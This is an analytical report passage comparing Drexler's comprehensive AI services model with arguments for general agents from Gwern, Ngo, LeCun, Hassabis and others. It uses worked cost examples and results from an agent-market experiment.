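1. They interpret the request and ask the port about anything unclear.
2. They suggest designs, using a model of what people are likely to approve of or object to.
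3. They build the program and test it.
4. They monitor it in use, assess the port's feedback and upgrade it.

The damage predictor never has to learn a second task. The collection is adaptable even though each product is specialised. A taxi firm could work the same way if each driver knew only one town but the firm's driving school could train someone for a new town in a week.

Drexler thinks discussions of intelligence often confuse learning with competence. In people the two go together, but a developer can use a learning algorithm to produce a translation program that doesn't itself learn. Development can then use far more data and computation than the finished program needs. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can pool the experience of a whole fleet, which may total millions of miles a day.

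A narrow task can still require broad knowledge. A program that translates any text would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler argues that training it for both quality and efficiency would direct all this knowledge at translation. Building his specialised systems separately could be expensive, because many of them would need the same knowledge.

Drexler also expects AI to speed up its own development. He hypothesises that AI can gradually automate every human task. If so, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of tasks that people now do. Research services would then improve the methods for building other services, without any program having to rewrite itself.

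Drexler concludes that a single general agent would offer little that a collection of AI services couldn't. He also considers services safer, because developers can test a stable product with a limited task before they release it. Some services would still be agents that plan and act in the world, but each would have a limited job.

### Gwern on tools and agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that AI systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. A tool AI answers questions and leaves the decisions to people, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, whereas an agent AI would drive the car. Gwern is arguing against the idea of making AI safe by restricting it to advice, rather than against Drexler's model, but the argument also matters for that model because many of the services in it are tools.

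Part of the argument is economic. The better the AI becomes, the more its users gain by letting it act alone. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, nine for the AI and one for a person to approve the result. Removing the person saves only 10% of the time. If the AI's part later falls to one second, the job takes 61 seconds, and removing the person makes it 61 times as fast.

Human supervision may also stop improving results. In advanced chess, people play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves, and later they chose among the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly help by preparing openings.

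Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. Suppose a machine fails above some setting between 1 and 1,000, and the aim is to find that setting in ten tests. A learner given results for ten random settings will have about 170 possibilities left on average. A learner that picks each setting can halve the remaining range every time by testing its middle, so ten tests are enough to find the answer. An agent can similarly choose how long to think about a question, which parts of the input to examine and which outside programs to use.

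The essay adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it can match the tool and do better where actions help. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. These conditions matter in practice. In the MuZero experiments, for instance, agents sometimes did worse when they searched more, although they could have kept their original move.

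These arguments favour agents that act over systems that only advise, but they don't favour general agents over specialised ones. The learner that picks its own settings and AlphaGo Zero are both agents with a single narrow task. Drexler's model allows such agents, and it also allows for choosing data well, since the development service can do this before it releases a product. Gwern's case is therefore an argument against services that need human approval at every step, but not against a collection of specialised agents.

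### Ngo on tasks that don't divide neatly

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler at length before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He largely accepts that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system can do nearly all of them, but he doubts that services will stay ahead after that.

Ngo's main objection to Drexler is that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. It isn't clear how one service could understand an idea and pass that understanding to another service that writes the essay. Even if each hand-off has only a 2% chance of losing something essential, about a third of projects that need 20 hand-offs will go wrong.

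Ngo allows that advanced AI may have parts, but he disputes that people will have specified those parts' roles and connections, or will at least be able to understand them. He expects training to find better arrangements than engineers can design. He points out that if any useful component counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the model would no longer exclude anything.

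In his summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah similarly observes that in image recognition and language processing, training one system on the whole task worked better than dividing the task into designed stages. He agrees that services will probably come first, because structured methods tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he rejects the claim that a single agent with every ability would be uncompetitive.

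Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, building them once in a single system would probably be more efficient. That system would be even more useful if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining.

The value of this speed depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose a general agent can start a new task today at 70% of full quality, while a development service needs ten days to build a specialist that works at 100%. The specialist's total output catches up after *d* days, when 0.7*d* = *d* − 10, so *d* is about 33. The general agent is better for a task that lasts a week, because the specialist would not be ready in time. If the task lasts years, the ten-day delay hardly matters, although the specialist must also earn back its development cost.

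Finally, a person or system has to combine the services. Ngo thinks that combining them well for unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so the coordinator may itself be a general agent. He expects Drexler to answer that the coordinator could also consist of limited services. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with an integrated one, which is an empirical question.

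### An economy of partial agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a small market of language-model agents with no central coordinator. Each agent has a fixed bid, a supply of money, and instructions that specify when it may act and what it should do. At each step, the highest bidder among the eligible agents acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and receives any reward from the task.

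Suppose a planner, a searcher and a writer act in turn, and a correct answer earns 10 units.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | 2 | 3 from the searcher | 1 |
| Searcher | 3 | 5 from the writer | 2 |
| Writer | 5 | 10 from the task | 5 |

The planner never produces an answer, but it earns money because its work makes the next step worth paying for. If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 5 units. Every agent also pays rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A new agent bids just above its competitors, so it gets at least one chance to act.

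Qi and colleagues compared markets of deliberately limited agents with "complete" agents that could attempt the whole task. On a test of financial research, each limited agent had one of four tools. Their market answered 52.5% of questions correctly on average, compared with 45.0% for the complete agent. In a chip-design task, where lower scores are better, the market scored 39.3 and a complete agent using the same model scored 43.1.

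Qi and colleagues report that the market raised accuracy in mathematics from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for a complete agent. The market's average was 43.9%, which is below the complete agent's score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of organisation, because the market practised on a series of training problems, while the complete agent's figure is the model's officially reported score.

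In a further test, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four tools to the financial market. It multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then shrank back to a single agent for the rest of training. Some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers think this happened because a specialist's instructions became precise about one kind of problem, while the generalist's became long and diluted.

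This result supports Drexler's view that task-focused agents can compete with one that has access to everything. However, it comes from one benchmark, and it measures which agents survived in the market, not whether the answers improved when the generalist joined. More importantly, every agent ran on the same general language model with fixed weights, and the specialists differed only in their instructions and tools. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of dividing work between copies of a generalist, not of training a separate narrow model for each job.

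It also answers only part of Ngo's objection. People chose the initial roles, but the market then changed the agents' instructions and the order in which they acted, so a useful division of labour can develop without anyone designing all of it. It is uncertain whether the resulting roles stay understandable, as Drexler would want.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

LeCun objects to the goal of general intelligence itself. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his podcast comments and a public reply from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who called LeCun "just plain incorrect". LeCun's 2026 paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv gives the argument in full.

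Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general because they judge generality by the tasks that people can do. Evolution prepared humans for tasks like walking, seeing and planning, which are hard to program. People are bad at chess, even though it is much easier to program. An ordinary computer can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest human player. Some animals also have abilities that people largely lack, such as finding their way by echoes.

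Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means performing well across all computable environments. Hassabis considers brains "extremely general" in the sense that they can in principle learn anything computable, as an idealised computer can, if they have enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis.

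Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to an idealised computer, and say that even if it were, limited time, memory and attention would still restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. People seem general to themselves because they don't notice the problems they can't handle.

Much of this dispute is about how much time a person is allowed. A patient person could carry out a chess program's steps with pencil and paper. If the program examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's work would take the person almost two years. Hassabis is right that the person could do it eventually, but nobody could play a game that way, as LeCun says.

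The chess example is also weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. Under the definition from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues given at the start of the report, generality means covering all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. Losing to a computer shows a limit on the difficulty Carlsen can handle, not on the kinds of task he can do. The example of echoes is better evidence because people can barely do that kind of task at all.

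Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and plan with world models, and they don't expect any single architecture to be best for everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues measure progress by speed of learning. This avoids the endless list of skills that a test of general performance would need, but the result still depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose one system learns board games in a day and household jobs in a year, while another learns either in a month. The first is faster on average only if board games make up more than about 92% of the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the goal to useful tasks, but they leave open how to define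 usefulness.

The new goal is less opposed to generality than the paper's title suggests. A system that could quickly learn any useful task would count as general under many definitions, including Hassabis's. The paper rejects the expectation that one system should already perform well at everything.

Hassabis and LeCun are closer on current AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both had told audiences at Davos that today's large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis had said current systems were "nowhere near" it. By May, according to The Decoder, Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence was possible within five years, while LeCun still denied that current AI was intelligent. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said that models still could not learn from experience. The ARC-AGI-3 results from September weaken that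 objection somewhat, because GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games during the test, although it kept what it learned in its context rather than its weights.

The paper repeats another of LeCun's arguments against language models, that errors compound over a long answer as they do over a long plan. If each word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer would be entirely right only 37% of the time. This assumes that the model can't correct its errors. In the programming contests, o3 corrected some of its own, so the calculation is too pessimistic for models that check their work.

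### Testing the finite-resource argument

Goldfeder and colleagues extend the finite-resource argument from the start of the report. They reason that as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the energy available for each falls to zero. This is correct for tasks that have nothing in common, but real tasks may share much of the knowledge they need.

Suppose each of ten tasks needs 9 units of shared knowledge, such as how to read English, and 1 unit of its own. A specialist costs 9 + 1 = 10 units, so ten specialists cost 100. A generalist learns the shared part once and costs 9 + 10 × 1 = 19. For someone who has only one task, however, a specialist at 10 is still cheaper than the generalist at 19. The balance changes with the amount of overlap:

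| Shared units | Own units per task | Ten specialists | One generalist for all ten | Tasks a buyer must need before the generalist is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 100 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 55 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 91 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | Never cheaper |

In the first row, a budget of 100 units covers ten tasks with specialists or 91 with a generalist. Neither approach can cover infinitely many tasks, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right that universal competence is impossible. But that doesn't give specialists an advantage on a finite set of related tasks. Negative transfer could reduce the generalist's advantage, but it would have to add more than 8 units per task to eliminate that advantage in the first row.

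The example assumes that 10 units are enough to do a task well. If extra resources keep improving performance, the case for specialists is stronger. With 19 units, a specialist can spend 9 on shared knowledge and 10 on its own task, while the generalist can spend only 1 on each of its tasks. A buyer who needs only that one task should choose the specialist.

But the developer of a general system can sell it to all ten groups of buyers. If each group provides 19 units of funding, the developer has 190. After spending 9 on shared knowledge, it has 181 left, or 18.1 for each task, compared with 10 for each specialist. The general system now wins on every task. Finite resources favour specialists when both sides have the same budget, but a general system may attract a larger one.

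Running costs matter as well. Suppose each use of a system costs a thousandth of its size. The 19-unit generalist then costs 0.019 units per use and a specialist costs 0.010. The generalist saves 81 units in development but costs 0.009 units more per use, so the specialists become cheaper overall after 9,000 uses.

Some large models avoid most of this extra computation by using only part of the network for each input. In the example, the generalist would use the shared part and the part for one task, a total of 10 units, the same as a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as evidence for specialisation, because different inputs use different parts. But each model is also a single system that handles many tasks, so supporters of generality can cite them too.

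Developers can also build the shared part once and fine-tune a copy for each task. In the first row of the table, this takes 9 units for the shared part and 1 for each of the ten copies, or 19 in total, although storing the complete copies still takes 100. The saving comes from shared training, so both a generalist and a team of specialists can get it.

### What AlphaFold is evidence for

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, which Hassabis's company developed and he co-authored, predicts that shape from the order of the molecules. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute its success to training and design choices made for this one problem. They think it "highly unlikely" that one AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

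Protein and laundry tasks probably share very little useful knowledge, so the third row of the cost table is the closest match. Each task there needs 1 shared unit and 9 of its own, so two specialists need 20 units in total and a generalist needs 19. Interference of just over half a unit per task would cancel the saving. It is reasonable to build separate systems for these two tasks, but this doesn't apply to translating and summarising documents, which have far more in common.

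The AlphaFold paper reports no result for a general model on protein structure. AlphaFold's success therefore shows that focused work can succeed, but doesn't show that broader training would have failed. A direct test would give both systems the same proteins, with shapes that nobody had published when training ended. It should test the general model with and without specialised software, because a general agent that can run programs could run AlphaFold and match its accuracy without containing the specialist's knowledge.

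A general agent that uses AlphaFold would fit Drexler's model well, since the agent would provide the service of choosing tools and AlphaFold would provide the prediction. It would also fit Goldfeder and colleagues' advice to build the strongest specialists and combine them where necessary. But a user who saw only the general agent would probably describe it as one AI that can predict protein structures.

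A system can concentrate its training on proteins without having human knowledge about proteins built in. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson and expect future systems to need less human knowledge of biology, but they think such systems would still benefit from concentrating their training on proteins. This benefit isn't guaranteed, because general models eventually beat a system with concentrated training in the programming contests. But programming is unusually close to what general models are trained on, and protein folding probably isn't.

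### Breadth, generality and adaptability

The taxi drivers at the start of the report differed in breadth (knowing many towns) and adaptability (learning a new one quickly). "General" can also refer to a third ability, combining what one already knows in new ways. A speaker who knows a hundred words and the rules of grammar can form sentences that nobody taught them, while someone relying on a phrasebook is limited to the sentences in it, even if there are a thousand.

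If we replaced a general system with separate programs for a long list of tasks, the main losses would be on tasks nobody had listed and on problems where progress in one field depends on ideas from another. A system that can use each new skill to learn the next can keep expanding its range beyond a fixed list.

*Position: Agentic Systems Should be General* (2026) argues for this kind of growth. It defines an agentic system as a general model plus tools and a strategy for using them. Developers often design such systems for narrow benchmarks and a single setting, such as a web browser. The paper calls for agents that do well in new environments, from computer terminals to biology and robotics, and for tests that reward adapting to them.

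The position paper's title seems to contradict that of Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, but both papers recommend measuring adaptability. The position paper's goal is one agent that works across many environments, while Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best result to be a strong specialist for each important task. Drexler's development service would also score well on adaptability if the test allowed it time to build something.

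### The predictions and the systems now in use

The views lead to different expectations, although current systems don't match any of them exactly.

| View | Prediction | Systems now in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler | Collections of services reach very advanced ability before any general agent, which would then add little | Users do buy AI as services, but one general model often provides many of them |
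| Gwern | Systems that act and choose their own data replace systems that only advise | Leading models now run programs and test their own work, though people still approve many decisions |
| Ngo | Services come first, then unified agents overtake them | General models have overtaken specialised systems in some fields, including programming contests |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | The best system for an important task will be a specialist | Concentrated training helps small models and some robots, but the best contest results come from general models |

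The biggest departure from Drexler's model is that developers now build many specialised services by adapting a general language model. In 2019, translation, speech recognition and image recognition were mostly separate products, trained separately. The same language model can now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Developers adapt it to a particular job with instructions, tools or fine-tuning.

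This supports Ngo's argument about shared faculties more than his prediction of a single unified agent. A company can use one model for ten services and still give each copy a separate task, separate permissions and no memory of the others. The cost example gives developers a reason to share the training, but not to merge the ten jobs. Drexler's safety argument also applies to the jobs, although a service is harder to limit when its model could do many other things.

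Language models also complicate Gwern's argument, because they acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, without choosing the data or acting on anything. Reinforcement learning and tool use then added a great deal to their abilities, as the contest results show, so the most capable systems now combine passive learning with action.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that language models currently dominate partly because shared software and benchmarks lead researchers to explore too few alternatives. If they are right, a different architecture could overtake language models on tasks such as controlling robots, where general training has had less success so far. A strong test would compare the best specialist with the best general system on the same important tasks and include the cost of building and running each. The contests come close to such a test for programming, but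 their results are little evidence about protein folding or housework.
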